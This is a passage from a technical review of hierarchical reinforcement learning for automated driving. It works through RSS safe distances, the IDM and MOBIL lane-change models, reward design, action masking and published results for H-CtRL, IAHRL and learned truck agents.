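None of this settles whether 60 metres was a safe gap in the first place. A year after proposing hard constraints below a learned policy, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, published a way to calculate safe gaps. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), turns the legal duty of care into formulas. For two cars in one lane, it assumes that the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The rear car keeps accelerating for the whole of its response time and then brakes only moderately. The safe distance is

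d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / (2b_min) − u² / (2b_max),

or zero if that is negative. Here v and u are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time and a is the rear car's greatest acceleration during it. The rear car brakes at b_min or harder, and the front car at b_max at most. The first two terms give the distance that the rear car covers before it reacts, the third gives its braking distance, and the last gives the front car's.

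Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values, so this example assumes a response time of 1 second, a = 0.7 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². The safe distance behind the truck is then 25 + 0.35 + 82.6 − 25 ≈ 83 metres. The truck is 60 metres away, so under RSS the following vehicle must brake at at least 4 m/s² after its response time, whereas the IDM brakes at 1.9 m/s².

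The table repeats the calculation for steady following at 20 m/s and for two more lenient sets of assumptions. The truck's desired speed is 25 m/s throughout.

| Situation | Gap under the IDM | RSS: 1 s response, truck brakes at 4 m/s² | RSS: 0.5 s response, truck brakes at 4 m/s² | RSS: 0.5 s response, truck brakes at 8 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck at 25 m/s, car ahead at 20 m/s | 60 m (example) | 83 m | 68 m | 28 m |
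| Both at 20 m/s, time gap set to 1.6 s | 44 m | 49 m | 37 m | 11 m |
| Both at 20 m/s, time gap set to 1 s | 29 m | 49 m | 37 m | 11 m |

An ordinary following distance can thus be shorter than the worst-case safe distance. The learned agent of Pathare, Laine and Chehreghani, for example, can choose a time gap of 1 second, which is short enough for this to happen. If the car ahead then brakes at 8 m/s² and the truck manages only 4 m/s² after half a second, the truck hits it at about 8 m/s. If the truck can also brake at 8 m/s², it stops with room to spare. Keeping a set distance therefore doesn't make a policy safe by itself, because safety also depends on the brakes and the delay. Treiber and Kesting's repair would even reduce the margin in the second row, by shortening the truck's following distance from 44 metres to 34, which is less than the 37 metres needed under the middle assumptions.

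A gap shorter than the RSS distance doesn't mean that a crash is likely. Kesting and colleagues observe that drivers often follow at well under a second without an accident, because the driver ahead rarely makes an emergency stop for no reason. The RSS distance allows for those rare stops, but keeping it slows traffic. A larger b_max covers more cases, but with an infinite b_max the truck would have to treat every car ahead as stationary, and at 25 m/s with a one-second response it would need a gap of 108 metres.

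In return, RSS offers a proof that the car avoids collisions. The car starts driving only when its gap is safe. Whenever the gap becomes unsafe, the required response prevents a collision until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped, and the argument then repeats. The proof no longer holds if the front car brakes harder than b_max. With several vehicles around, the car calculates an acceleration limit for each one and obeys the strictest. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) has since applied formal verification to the rules for cars driving in the same direction and, separately, to those for cars driving towards each other. Since RSS only sets a limit, a car could follow the IDM while its gap is safe and switch to the required braking when it is not.

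### Cut-ins and dense traffic

The IDM brakes too hard when a car merges into a small gap ahead. Kesting, Treiber and Helbing simulated a car pulling in 10 metres ahead of the ego vehicle. The time gap dropped to 0.45 seconds, but it was not shrinking because both cars were doing 80 km/h. With their settings, the IDM formula gives braking of about 16 m/s², so the simulated car braked at its limit of 8 m/s². On a real road, braking that hard would endanger anyone behind.

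Their improved model also calculates how much braking would avoid a crash if the vehicle ahead kept its present acceleration for the next few seconds. When the IDM brakes far harder than that, the improved model brakes at roughly the comfortable rate plus 1% of the IDM's rate. In this cut-in, the calculation showed that no braking was needed, and the improved model's braking stayed within 2 m/s². The car slowed to 69 km/h. The IDM's violent braking slowed it only 1 km/h more, to 68 km/h.

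In a more dangerous cut-in test, the ego vehicle was doing 110 km/h when a car doing 80 km/h pulled in 10 metres ahead. Both models braked at close to the limit at first, but the improved one eased off the brakes sooner. Its smallest gap was 4 metres, compared with 5.5 metres for the IDM.

The improved model is more comfortable because it assumes the merging driver will not brake hard. With a half-second response and the same braking limits as in the middle RSS column, the safe distance at 80 km/h is about 45 metres, so RSS would require at least 4 m/s² of braking after the gentler cut-in. If the merging driver made an emergency stop from 10 metres ahead, a following car with equally good brakes would hit the merging car, because it would travel 11 metres in the half second before it reacted. Engineers have put a version of the improved model into real test cars anyway, which is understandable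 because drivers would not buy a cruise control that made an emergency stop for every cut-in.

In dense traffic, IDM vehicles can amplify a small disturbance into stop-and-go waves. Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing simulated identical IDM vehicles on a circular road and found that a small disturbance died out at low and very high densities but could grow from one car to the next at densities in between. With their settings, which are nearly the same as the truck's, congested traffic was always unstable in this way. A lower maximum acceleration, a shorter time gap or a higher comfortable braking rate makes the waves worse. The improved 2009 model, with twice the maximum acceleration for cars, damped disturbances in nearly all simulated cases, even when up to 40% of the vehicles were trucks.

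A learned agent that sets the time gap may get the ego vehicle to its destination sooner by choosing a shorter gap, but this may also start a jam behind it. Treiber and Kesting note that in their simulator the car whose braking causes a traffic breakdown is not affected by it, so a reward for the ego vehicle's own progress would not reflect that harm.

They also describe an alternative that needs no learning. A table lists five traffic situations, such as approaching a jam or leaving one, and gives the factors for scaling a, b and T in each. Only five of its fifteen entries differ from 1. For example, cars brake early when they approach a jam, and follow closely and accelerate briskly when they leave it. Road capacity rose by about 0.3% for every additional 1% of vehicles that used the table. A learned agent above the IDM would have much the same job, and a few hand-written rules may already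 do it fairly well.

### Steering

For lane keeping, Hoel and colleagues use the two-point visual control model, which Salvucci and Gray published in 2004 to describe how people steer. The inputs are the directions of two points on the road. The near point lies in the middle of the lane a short way ahead. The far point can be the place where the lane disappears in the distance, or the vehicle ahead. If θₙ and θ_f are the angles between the car's heading and these points, the steering angle φ changes at the rate

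dφ/dt = k_f · dθ_f/dt + kₙ · dθₙ/dt + k_I · θₙ,

where the three k's are constants that the designer chooses. The first two terms turn the wheel when a point drifts to one side. The last term keeps turning it until the near point is straight ahead, which corrects any remaining error in position. With the far point alone, the car would drive smoothly but might stay off-centre. With the near point alone, it would notice bends late and tend to weave.

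To change lanes, the system moves the points to the new lane. If the lane is 3.2 metres wide and the near point is 10 metres ahead, θₙ jumps from 0 to about 18 degrees, and the same formula steers the vehicle into the new lane and straightens it. A designer would normally limit or smooth a jump this large.

The formula has no input for other vehicles, so it steers the same way whether the lane is occupied or empty. It also depends entirely on a correct estimate of the lane's position. If the camera mistakes an old road marking for the edge of the lane, even accurate steering will follow the wrong line.

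Simple simulators also leave out the limits of tyre grip. Hoel and colleagues and Liu and colleagues use kinematic models, which calculate the vehicle's path from its speed and steering angle without any tyre forces. For small angles, the sideways acceleration is about v²φ/L, with φ in radians and L the distance between the axles. For a car with L = 2.8 metres and its front wheels turned by 2 degrees, this gives a gentle 1.2 m/s² at 10 m/s. At 25 m/s it gives 7.8 m/s², which is close to the limit on a dry road and beyond it on a wet one, where a real car would start to slide but the simulated car would still follow the bend. Tests in such a simulator therefore don't show that a steering policy can hold the lane in an emergency.

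### Lane changes with MOBIL

MOBIL stands for "minimizing overall braking induced by lane changes". As Kesting, Treiber and Helbing (2008), in *Agents for Traffic Simulation*, explain, it takes the accelerations from a car-following model such as the IDM and compares them before and after a possible lane change. Its inputs are thus the speeds and gaps of the vehicles nearby, and its output is a yes or no. It first checks a safety condition,

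ãₙ ≥ −b_safe,

where ãₙ is the acceleration of the new follower, the vehicle that would be directly behind after the change. The limit b_safe is about 4 m/s². If the change passes, MOBIL checks whether it is worthwhile:

(ãₑ − aₑ) + p[(ãₙ − aₙ) + (ãₒ − aₒ)] > a_th.

The letters e, n and o stand for the ego vehicle, the new follower and the old follower, and the tilde marks accelerations after the lane change. The politeness factor p sets the weight given to the effect on the two followers. The threshold a_th, which is 0.1 m/s² in the truck simulation, prevents lane changes for a trivial gain.

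The truck from the earlier example is braking at 1.9 m/s² behind the slower car. Suppose nobody is behind the truck in its own lane, and the left lane is clear ahead, so the truck could hold its speed there. A car in the left lane is 60 metres behind the truck, driving at its desired speed of 30 m/s. Its other IDM settings are the same as the truck's. If the truck pulls out, the car will brake at 2.7 m/s², which is under the limit of 4 m/s², so the lane change passes the safety check.

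With p = 0, the truck gains 1.9 m/s² and changes lanes. With p = 1, the sum is 1.9 − 2.7 = −0.8, so it stays in its lane. The decision changes at p ≈ 0.66. Politeness can also favour a lane change. If a faster car were stuck behind the truck, that car would gain from the lane change, and a truck with a high enough p might move over just to let it pass. *Modeling lane-changing decisions with MOBIL* describes the faster driver in this situation as "pushy" for getting a slower one to make way.

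In the model, politeness (p) does not affect the safety condition, so selfish and polite drivers keep to the same limit. In practice, politeness may still affect safety, because a selfish driver takes every permitted gap for the smallest advantage. *Non-local Evasive Overtaking of Downstream Incidents in Distributed Behavior Planning* (2022) cites studies in which automated vehicles with a high p improved both safety and traffic flow among human drivers. Hoel and colleagues set p to 0 in the rule-based driver they compared their agents with, which they considered fairer because the agents also ignored other drivers' losses.

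The gap that the safety condition requires depends on b_safe and the follower's speed. For the car doing 30 m/s, the smallest permitted gap is 50 metres with a b_safe of 4 m/s², and 70 metres with the 2 m/s² that Liu and colleagues use. If the car were doing 25 m/s, the same speed as the truck, the smallest gap at 4 m/s² would be 17 metres. RSS is much stricter, and under the middle assumptions in the table it would require 91 metres for the car doing 30 m/s. MOBIL's condition means only that the new follower can slow down in time if it reacts at once, as the IDM does, and if the truck doesn't then brake hard. Kesting, Treiber and Helbing write that lane changes cause no crashes as long as the car-following model itself is crash-free. All the IDM's problems with delay and limited brakes therefore apply to MOBIL too.

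MOBIL adds problems of its own. It judges the accelerations as though the lane change were already complete, but the truck of Pathare, Laine and Chehreghani needs 4 seconds to cross, and in that time a car closing at 5 m/s gets 20 metres nearer. When vehicles are side by side, the gap between them is negative. The IDM squares the gap, so a car that overlaps the truck by 15 metres gives the same result as one that is 15 metres away. Treiber and Kesting therefore require the model to return a prohibitively strong braking value whenever the gap is negative.

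MOBIL accounts only for the immediate effect on the nearest vehicles. Treiber and Kesting deliberately left out the preparation for a lane change, so a car using the model will not slow down to reach a gap further back, or leave a fast lane because its exit is coming up. The model also leaves out bans on overtaking on the right, although a designer can add a preference for one lane. *Non-local Evasive Overtaking* extends the rule with an incentive based on traffic further ahead, which connected vehicles can report to one another. A learned agent could take over this planning, because choosing a slower lane now can increase its discounted return if that lets it reach an exit later. MOBIL's safety condition could still block the change if the gap was too small.

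## How a learned agent chooses among fixed policies

An agent can learn to choose among these fixed policies, or to set their targets, with ordinary reinforcement learning. The one change is that each choice lasts for many time steps, during which a fixed policy drives.

### The training loop

For an agent that learns Q-values, the loop has five steps:

1. The agent observes the ego vehicle and the traffic around it.
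2. It chooses a low-level policy or a target, usually the one with the highest Q-value but sometimes a random one.
3. The chosen policy drives for p time steps and recalculates acceleration and steering at each of them.
4. The program adds up the discounted rewards from those steps. It stores the total with the starting state, the choice and the final state.
5. The program draws a batch of stored decisions from memory and updates the Q-values.

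If the decision interval lasts k steps, the return over it is

R = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ.

Lecture slides from the University of Toronto give the matching update for options:

Q(s, o) ← Q(s, o) + α[R + γᵏ max Q(s′, o′) − Q(s, o)].

Here o is the chosen policy, s′ is the state in which it stops, and the maximum is over every policy o′ that may start there. The learning rate α sets how far one update moves the estimate. The update omits the states between the policy's start and stop, so the agent never has to learn the value of a particular pedal position.

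The exponent on γ is easy to get wrong. Suppose a car changes lanes for 4 seconds at 20 m/s and can then drive at its top speed of 25 m/s for good. The reward per second is the speed divided by 25, the lane change costs 1, and γ is 0.99 per second. The return over the interval is

R = −1 + 0.8 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + 0.99³) ≈ 2.15.

Driving at top speed forever is worth 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100, so the update moves the Q-value towards 2.15 + 0.99⁴ × 100 ≈ 98.2. If the program discounted the 100 only once, it would get 101.2, more than the car could earn by driving at top speed from the start. This mistake favours long manoeuvres over short ones, so it would matter for the truck of Pathare and colleagues, whose lane changes last four times as long as its other decisions.

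Published systems don't always follow the textbook formula. *Imagination-Augmented Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interactive Autonomous Driving* (Lee, Jung and Seo, 2023) discounts the rewards within a 30-step interval step by step, but its printed update multiplies the value of the final state by γ only once. With γ = 0.99, a reward on the last step of an interval has a weight of 0.75, while a reward one step later has a weight of 0.99. All the intervals are equally long, so this doesn't favour any one policy, but it makes the agent more far-sighted than the textbook formula would with the same γ.

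*Elements of Effective Deep Reinforcement Learning towards Tactical Driving Decision Making* (Liu, Hou and colleagues, 2018) averages the rewards over an interval instead of adding them up. The average does not reflect the interval's length, so four seconds at a reward of 0.8 count the same as one second.

They also noticed that a command can change meaning while the car carries it out. "Change to the right lane" refers to the next lane until the car crosses the line, and to the lane beyond it afterwards. An agent that repeats the command at every step can therefore make the car overshoot and correct itself. In their system, the agent issues the command once and then sends empty actions while the trajectory planner completes the lane change. Lane-keeping decisions can be shorter than lane changes, so that the agent reacts sooner when it is not changing lanes.

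### Which reward terms can go

A reward term affects the agent's driving only if the agent's choices can change the outcome being rewarded or penalized. The agent picks the policy with the highest Q-value, so a term that adds the same amount to the Q-value of every available policy doesn't change which policy the agent picks.

If the low-level policy keeps a time gap of more than one second in every lane, a penalty for shorter gaps is always zero and doesn't affect the agent's choice. A constant penalty of 0.1 per second for road noise lowers every Q-value by 0.1 / (1 − 0.99) = 10 and also changes no decision, unless a crash would end the episode and stop the penalty.

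A lane choice shows what remains once the distance penalty has gone. A car with a top speed of 25 m/s is behind a truck doing 20 m/s, and the left lane is free. A low-level policy keeps the distance in both lanes. With the same reward as before, the car earns 0.8 per second behind the truck and 1 per second in the left lane, and changing lanes costs 1. Suppose the left lane stays free for n seconds, after which the car is back to 20 m/s. Ignoring the time the manoeuvre takes, the extra reward is

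0.2 × (1 + 0.99 + … + 0.99ⁿ⁻¹) = 20 × (1 − 0.99ⁿ).

This exceeds the penalty of 1 when 0.99ⁿ is below 0.95, or n is greater than about 5.1. The lane change is therefore worthwhile if the lane stays free for a little over 5 seconds. If crossing takes 4 seconds at the truck's speed and the car then accelerates at 1 m/s², the lane has to stay free for about 12 seconds after the decision.

The agent can learn these thresholds from the reward if the training traffic contains both short and long openings and the state shows enough of the road ahead to tell them apart. It does not need a distance term, because it cannot earn more than 0.8 per second behind the truck.

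The argument depends on what the low-level policies do. *BXRL* (2026), a study of how to explain agents' behaviour, uses a highway simulation in which the agent raises or lowers its target speed or changes its target lane. Two proportional controllers, which correct in proportion to the remaining error, then act 15 times per decision. Such a controller brings the car to its target speed whether or not a vehicle is in the way. The agent still has to avoid collisions, so the reward includes a collision term as well as terms for speed and for keeping to the right-hand lane.

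Pathare and colleagues' truck is a less obvious case. The IDM maintains the gap, but the agent sets the desired time gap to 1, 2 or 3 seconds, so its choices affect the distance. Their 2026 reward has no distance term, so the agent can learn when 1 second is too short only from the penalty for a crash, and crashes may be very rare in training.

Some penalty terms have to stay in the reward because a low-level policy does not always prevent the outcomes they penalize. Liu, Hou and colleagues leave speed to a rule-based planner that stops for red lights in most situations. In some corner cases it still lets the car into the junction, so the reward subtracts 1 for entering on red. A similar penalty applies when the car is about to crash. The reward has no term for speeding because the planner enforces the limit. They also left out a penalty for following closely, reasoning that it could easily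 conflict with the other terms and with reaching the destination.

### H-CtRL: nine controllers and one agent

*A Safe Hierarchical Planning Framework for Complex Driving Scenarios* (Jinning Li and colleagues, 2021) presents H-CtRL, which extends the design from the narrow task of lane choice to busy junctions, where the low-level policies must also steer around other vehicles.

Each of the nine low-level policies is a Constrained Iterative Linear Quadratic Regulator (CILQR), an optimiser that searches for the lowest-cost sequence of accelerations and steering angles over the next N steps, subject to constraints on how the car can move and where it is safe to be. It starts with a guess at the trajectory and approximates the problem near that guess using linear motion and quadratic costs. It solves this simpler problem directly, uses the solution as its next guess, and repeats. A convergence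 proof shows that the result approaches a local optimum, which is a plan that no small change would improve, though a very different plan might be better.

The nine regulators differ in their target speeds, which are 0, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 m/s. The one with a target of 0 yields to everything. A high target makes CILQR aggressive, because the cost function penalises driving below the target speed and the optimiser searches for a way past slower cars whenever there is a gap. No single target speed suits a whole trip through a junction, so the agent repeatedly chooses among them.

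Once a second, the agent receives the positions, speeds and headings of the nearest vehicles, along with its goal of turning left, turning right or going straight. It then picks one of the nine regulators to control the car for ten steps of 0.1 seconds. The agent is a Double DQN, a variant of DQN that uses one network to pick the best next action and another to estimate its value, because a single network tends to overestimate the value of the action it picks.

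The reward is proportional to progress along the route, with a penalty if the episode ends early for reasons such as a collision or a failure of the low-level controller. Li and colleagues write that, because of the low-level controllers, they no longer need to worry about "various tedious design details" of the reward function.

The agent was trained and tested separately on a crowded intersection and a roundabout. The other vehicles followed recordings of real traffic from the INTERACTION dataset. The ego vehicle started at the edge of the map at a random moment in the recording and had 50 seconds to get through. The comparison covered 100 episodes per method on each map.

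| Method | Intersection: collisions | Intersection: completed | Roundabout: collisions | Roundabout: completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CILQR at 3 m/s only | 7% | 24% | 5% | 17% |
| CILQR at 9 m/s only | 59% | 9% | 47% | 22% |
| Random choice each second | 36% | 17% | 32% | 28% |
| H-CtRL | 10% | 85% | 8% | 91% |

Training improved the agent's choices. It had the same nine regulators as the random chooser, but it crashed about a quarter as often and completed three to five times as many trips. In one left turn, it approached at about 6 m/s, slowed down, stopped for oncoming cars and then accelerated out of the intersection. It had no explicit reward for yielding, but stopping led to the most progress without a crash.

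The table is weaker evidence that switching between regulators is necessary. Li and colleagues show only two of the nine regulators on their own because a full list would be tedious, and those two are easy to beat. The 3 m/s regulator covers at most 150 metres before time runs out, and a constant 5 or 6 m/s might have completed far more trips. About a third of the 9 m/s regulator's episodes ended with neither a collision nor a completed trip, although a car at that speed can cover 450 metres in the time limit. Optimiser failures may account for many of these episodes.

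According to the paper's abstract, the low-level controllers guarantee safety, but a collision rate of 8% to 10% is hard to reconcile with that claim. Some of the collisions, including some at 3 m/s, may occur because the recorded traffic does not react, so a car behind can run into the ego vehicle. No controller could fully prevent that. The paper doesn't report which vehicle hit the other, so the share of such collisions is unknown.

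Replay does not explain why the collision rate at the intersection rises from 7% to 59% with the target speed. If the safety constraints always held, a higher target speed would get the car through sooner without causing collisions. Li and colleagues write that the 9 m/s regulator compromises safety to maintain its speed. They also describe the optimisers' safety constraints as a huge penalty for dangerous positions. Other terms in the objective can still outweigh this penalty, or the optimiser can get stuck at a poor local solution. Even strict constraints would be only as reliable as the predicted positions of the other cars.

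H-CtRL's safety therefore depends on the agent avoiding the fast regulators when they are dangerous. The agent learns to do this from the crash penalty, so that term could not have been removed. With 100 episodes, a measured rate of 10% is compatible with a true rate of about 5% to 17%, so the table cannot show whether H-CtRL is less safe than the slow regulator.

The car also braked very hard whenever it met an obstacle or the vehicle ahead slowed down. Li and colleagues attribute this to the regulators, which had safety constraints but did not optimise comfort. The reward had no comfort term either, so it gave the agent no incentive to choose a lower speed earlier.

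### Removing choices before the agent picks one

With a crash penalty, the agent learns to avoid a bad choice only after trying it or something similar. Action masking removes the choice. Mukadam, Cosgun and Fujimura introduced a version for lane changes, called Q-masking, in 2017. *Automated Lane Change Strategy using Proximal Policy Optimization-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ye, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes it as a mask on the network's output Q-values. The mask lets the designer combine the learned values with prior knowledge, constraints and information from the low-level controller.

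Suppose the car is in the leftmost lane and the network gives "left" a Q-value of 95, "stay" 90 and "right" 85. The mask removes "left", so the agent chooses "stay", which has the highest remaining value. *Tactical Decision Making for Emergency Vehicles Based on A Combinational Learning Method* (2020) applies such a rule to lane changes off the edge of the road and to speeds above the maximum. With PPO, the program sets the probability of a forbidden action to zero and scales up the others. If "left", "stay" and "right" have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, the last two become 75% and 25%.

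Masking also keeps the agent from exploring invalid choices. In *Learning When to Drive in Intersections* (2019), the agent chooses which car to follow, and a model predictive controller, another kind of optimiser, does the driving. Sometimes there are fewer cars than options. In earlier work, the designers gave the agent a large negative reward for choosing a car that did not exist, and it quickly learned not to. The mask rules out those choices, so the agent no longer has to learn to avoid them and the penalty is unnecessary.

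*Lane Change Decision-making through Deep Reinforcement Learning with Rule-based Constraints* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) keeps a penalty of this kind. If the agent selects a lane beyond the edge of the road, the car stays in its lane and the agent loses 5 points, a penalty that masking the action would make unnecessary.

The mask has to apply during learning too. Suppose a car is stuck behind a 20 m/s truck and an endless line of traffic blocks the left lane. Staying behind the truck is worth 80 under the reward used earlier. If the network assigns the blocked lane change a value of 99 and the update takes the maximum over all actions, the update moves the value of staying towards 0.8 + 0.99 × 99 ≈ 98.8. The agent would then have no reason to avoid getting stuck there. If the maximum covers only the permitted actions, the update gives the correct value, 0.8 + 0.99 × 80 = 80.

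*Deep Constrained Q-learning* (2020) builds the constraints into the update in this way and compares the resulting agent with one that checks them only when it picks an action. The reward measures only how closely the actual speed matches the desired speed, because a low-level controller in SUMO keeps the distance to other vehicles. The lane-change penalty is replaced by a constraint that limits the number of lane changes within a set time. A higher limit makes the agent more flexible but probably leads to more lane changes. The designer can instead permit an optional lane change only if it is expected to raise the speed by a certain amount within a certain time, much like MOBIL's threshold.

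Liu, Hou and colleagues apply masking only after training, to block bad actions that the agent has learned to avoid but may still pick occasionally because the observations are noisy and the learned values are imperfect. A few simple rules can catch the obvious cases and are easier to debug than a complete rule-based driver.

It is easy to tell that a lane doesn't exist, but whether a lane change is safe depends on what the other drivers will do. Designers have handled this in several ways:

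- Wang and colleagues assume that the other cars keep their speed and lane. Their controller cancels a lane change if the predicted paths come too close together.
- Isele, Nakhaei and Fujimura (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning on Autonomous Vehicles*, predict the other vehicles' movements at intersections and let the agent explore only actions that the predictions show to be safe. The predictions are probabilities, so the guarantee is one too.
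- *Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a system that works out every position the surrounding vehicles could reach and removes any lane change that might conflict with one of them. If no safe action remains, adaptive cruise control takes over.

The first approach permits the most lane changes but misses a car that moves into the same gap from the other side. Wang and colleagues wanted "absolute security" from their rule, but their reward still subtracts 10 for a collision. Planning for every possible position is much safer, but in dense traffic it may leave the agent few lane changes to choose from.

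### A one-line reward for lane changes

Huegle, Kalweit and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamic Interaction-Aware Scene Understanding for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving*, come close to the simplest form of the whole design. The agent chooses every 2 seconds whether to keep its lane, move left or move right. Fixed controllers handle acceleration and collision avoidance, and a safety module keeps the distance to the vehicle ahead. The reward fits on one line:

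r = 1 − |v − v_d| / v_d − p,

where v is the speed, v_d the desired speed and p a penalty that applies only when the agent chooses a lane change. At 8 m/s with a desired speed of 10 m/s, the car earns 0.8.

*Deep Surrogate Q-Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2020) uses the same formula and sets p to 0.01. At a desired speed of 10 m/s, a lane change then increases the total reward if it brings the car a little over 0.1 m/s closer to that speed for a single step. With the penalty of 1 in the earlier example, the car had to gain 5 m/s for 5 seconds. The smaller penalty does little more than stop the agent from changing lanes for no benefit. *Self-Interest and Systemic Benefits* (2025) trains lane-changing agents on a similar reward, a weighted speed minus a weighted lane-change penalty. The penalty is there partly to account for the effect on surrounding traffic.

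Huegle and colleagues let the agent choose unsafe lane changes instead of masking them, but the car then stays in its lane. A blocked lane change earns the same return as staying, minus p, so the two Q-values differ by only p. If p is 0.01, small errors in the network can easily hide this difference, and the agent may keep choosing lane changes that the safety module has to block.

A study of traffic lights suggests that this can also slow down learning. *Safe and Psychologically Pleasant Traffic Signal Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compared masking with a safety layer that ensures safety outside the agent's own choice. Two of the five agents with the safety layer got stuck at a total reward of about −3,000. The other three, and all five agents with masking, reached about −1,800, and the masked agents learned faster. Five training runs per method is a small sample, and controlling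 a traffic light is very different from controlling a car.

Fixed low-level policies also let Huegle and colleagues train the agent without having it drive. They recorded 500,000 steps of a rule-based driver that changed lanes at random whenever the safety module permitted it, and trained the agent only on these recordings. This works because the low-level policies stay the same, so a lane change in a given situation has the same consequences whichever driver chose it. If the low-level policies were still learning, the old recordings would gradually become wrong.

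In tests on a simulated ring road with temporary fast lanes, the learned agent spent 39% of its driving time in them, while a car following SUMO's own lane-change rules rarely used them. A version of the agent that received information only about its own lane and the two next to it was much slower because it couldn't detect fast lanes farther over. Huegle and colleagues report how well the agent chooses lanes but give no collision counts, so their results don't establish how safe the complete system is.

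### Calculating the plans before choosing

H-CtRL's agent has to learn from experience what each regulator will do. In IAHRL, the system of Lee and colleagues, every low-level planner first calculates the path it would take if chosen. The agent receives these paths and the predicted paths of the surrounding vehicles before picking a planner. An attention network compares the paths. It learns how much weight to give each vehicle, and the order in which the vehicles are listed does not affect the result.

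At intersections and roundabouts the agent chooses between two planners, one with a target speed above 5 km/h and one with a target speed below it, which in practice means going or waiting. On a multi-lane road it can also change lanes. Each planner generates many smooth curves and selects the one with the lowest combined penalty for jerky movement, slow progress towards the target and distance from the target position. When there is a car ahead, the target position is behind it by 3 metres plus the distance that car travels in 2.5 seconds. The chosen planner controls the car for 30 steps and recalculates its path at each step.

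A separate perception module predicts the paths of the other vehicles, and its predictions are the same for both of the ego vehicle's plans. So they cannot show that an oncoming driver would slow down if the ego vehicle went first. The agent has to learn such reactions from the rewards that follow its choices.

Lee and colleagues write that their planners make the reward much easier to specify because they handle requirements such as keeping a safe distance and staying on the right side of the road. But the reward still subtracts 2 whenever the car collides or fails to keep a safe distance. The planner controls the distance only to the car ahead in the same lane, while the choice between going and waiting also affects the distance to crossing traffic, so the agent can still learn from a penalty. The other terms are a reward for speed and a deduction of 1 for each step the agent survives.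 With the printed weights, the formula never gives a positive reward at the intersections, yet the average returns there are positive, so the printed formula can't be quite right.

They tested IAHRL in CARLA among vehicles that ignored traffic lights, and compared it with their own version of H-CtRL, which used the same planners as IAHRL instead of CILQR. Each pair of figures gives the success rate and the collision rate over 100 episodes. Coming closer than the safe distance counted as a collision.

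| Task | Random choice every 30 steps | H-CtRL | IAHRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-way intersection | 85% / 15% | 85% / 15% | 96% / 3% |
| Four-way intersection | 79% / 21% | 89% / 10% | 95% / 5% |
| Five-way intersection | 83% / 17% | 95% / 4% | 97% / 3% |
| Roundabout | 39% / 52% | 86% / 12% | 98% / 1% |
| Lane change | 58% / 42% | 81% / 19% | 100% / 0% |

At the three-way intersection, H-CtRL's trained agent succeeded no more often than random choice, though it took fewer steps (320 instead of 411). The planners alone were good enough for most trips there. The agent's choices mattered much more at the roundabout. H-CtRL tended to wait until the roundabout was empty and took 749 steps on average, while IAHRL moved into gaps between vehicles and took 526. According to Lee and colleagues, most of IAHRL's remaining collisions at the intersections and the roundabout began when other vehicles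 crashed into each other and blocked the road. The ego vehicle then drove up slowly and stopped closer than the safe distance.

IAHRL differs from H-CtRL in both its network and its inputs, so the table doesn't show which made the difference. In a separate test at the four-way intersection, Lee and colleagues cut the planned and predicted paths to the current position or to three steps, and the agent drove recklessly and often collided. It did well with more than six steps, so the paths are an important part of the improvement.

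The agent also depends on good predictions. When Lee and colleagues added random errors to the paths at the five-way intersection, the collision rate rose from 3% to 11% with the smallest errors they tried, a standard deviation of 0.1 in position, and to 22% with errors ten times as large. These are large increases, though Lee and colleagues describe the loss of performance as slight.

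## Whether the division makes learning safer

The tests of H-CtRL and IAHRL don't show how an agent in direct control would have driven. To find out, researchers have to train two agents on the same reward in the same traffic, with only one controlling the speed or steering directly. Few studies do this, and most of those also change several other things.

### The two trucks of 2018

In an early example, Hoel and colleagues trained two truck agents. The lane-only agent leaves the speed to the IDM, while the speed-and-lane agent chooses both. Both agents trained on the reward described earlier, which was the distance covered minus penalties for lane changes, near collisions and crashes.

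Hoel and colleagues tested each agent with two kinds of neural network. The plain network takes in all 27 numbers of the state at once, so it has to learn separately what a close vehicle means in each of the eight places on the list. The convolutional network processes every vehicle with the same weights and keeps only the largest outputs, so the order of the vehicles doesn't matter. They trained each of the four combinations of agent and network five times, with different random seeds. After every 50,000 training steps, the agent drove 1,000 new random episodes of 800 metres.

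The performance index for an episode is

(distance driven / 800 m) × (agent's mean speed / reference driver's mean speed),

where the reference driver uses the IDM and MOBIL in the same episode. These are the results after training:

| Network | Agent | Collision-free episodes | Performance index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | Lane-only | 100% | 1.01 |
| Convolutional | Speed-and-lane | 100% | 1.10 |
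| Plain | Lane-only | 98% | 0.98 |
| Plain | Speed-and-lane | 86% | 0.96 |

With the plain network, direct control of the speed led to seven times as many collisions as using the IDM. Extending training to 20 million steps didn't change the results, but the better network removed the difference. The IDM therefore made up for the plain network's weakness, and an agent with the better network didn't need it to avoid collisions in this traffic.

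The index penalizes crashes only lightly. The plain speed-and-lane agent crashed in one episode out of seven, yet it scored only 0.02 less than an agent that crashed in one out of fifty. A crash in the last few metres of an episode barely lowers the score, and fast driving in the other episodes can make up for a crash earlier in an episode.

The 100% figures also come from only 800 km of driving, spread over a thousand episodes. Knox and colleagues estimate that a drunk teenager drives about 2,000 km between crashes. This comparison slightly disadvantages the truck, because the simulated cars changed speed much more often than real ones do.

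With the convolutional network, the lane-only agent was collision-free by 100,000 steps and the speed-and-lane agent by 400,000. At one decision per second, the difference is about 83 hours of simulated driving. But at 100,000 steps the lane-only agent was still just staying in its lane, and it took around 600,000 steps to match the reference driver's performance. The speed-and-lane agent matched it by about 250,000 steps, while still having some collisions.

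Hoel and colleagues attribute the final score of 1.10 to the agent's freedom to combine speed and lane decisions, and conclude that the two should not be completely separate. The IDM's settings may account for part of the gain. Its maximum acceleration was 0.7 m/s², while the speed-and-lane agent could accelerate at 2 m/s². After following a car at 20 m/s, the agent could return to 25 m/s in 2.5 seconds, while the IDM would need more than 7. A lane-only agent using an IDM with a higher maximum acceleration might have scored closer to the speed-and-lane agent.

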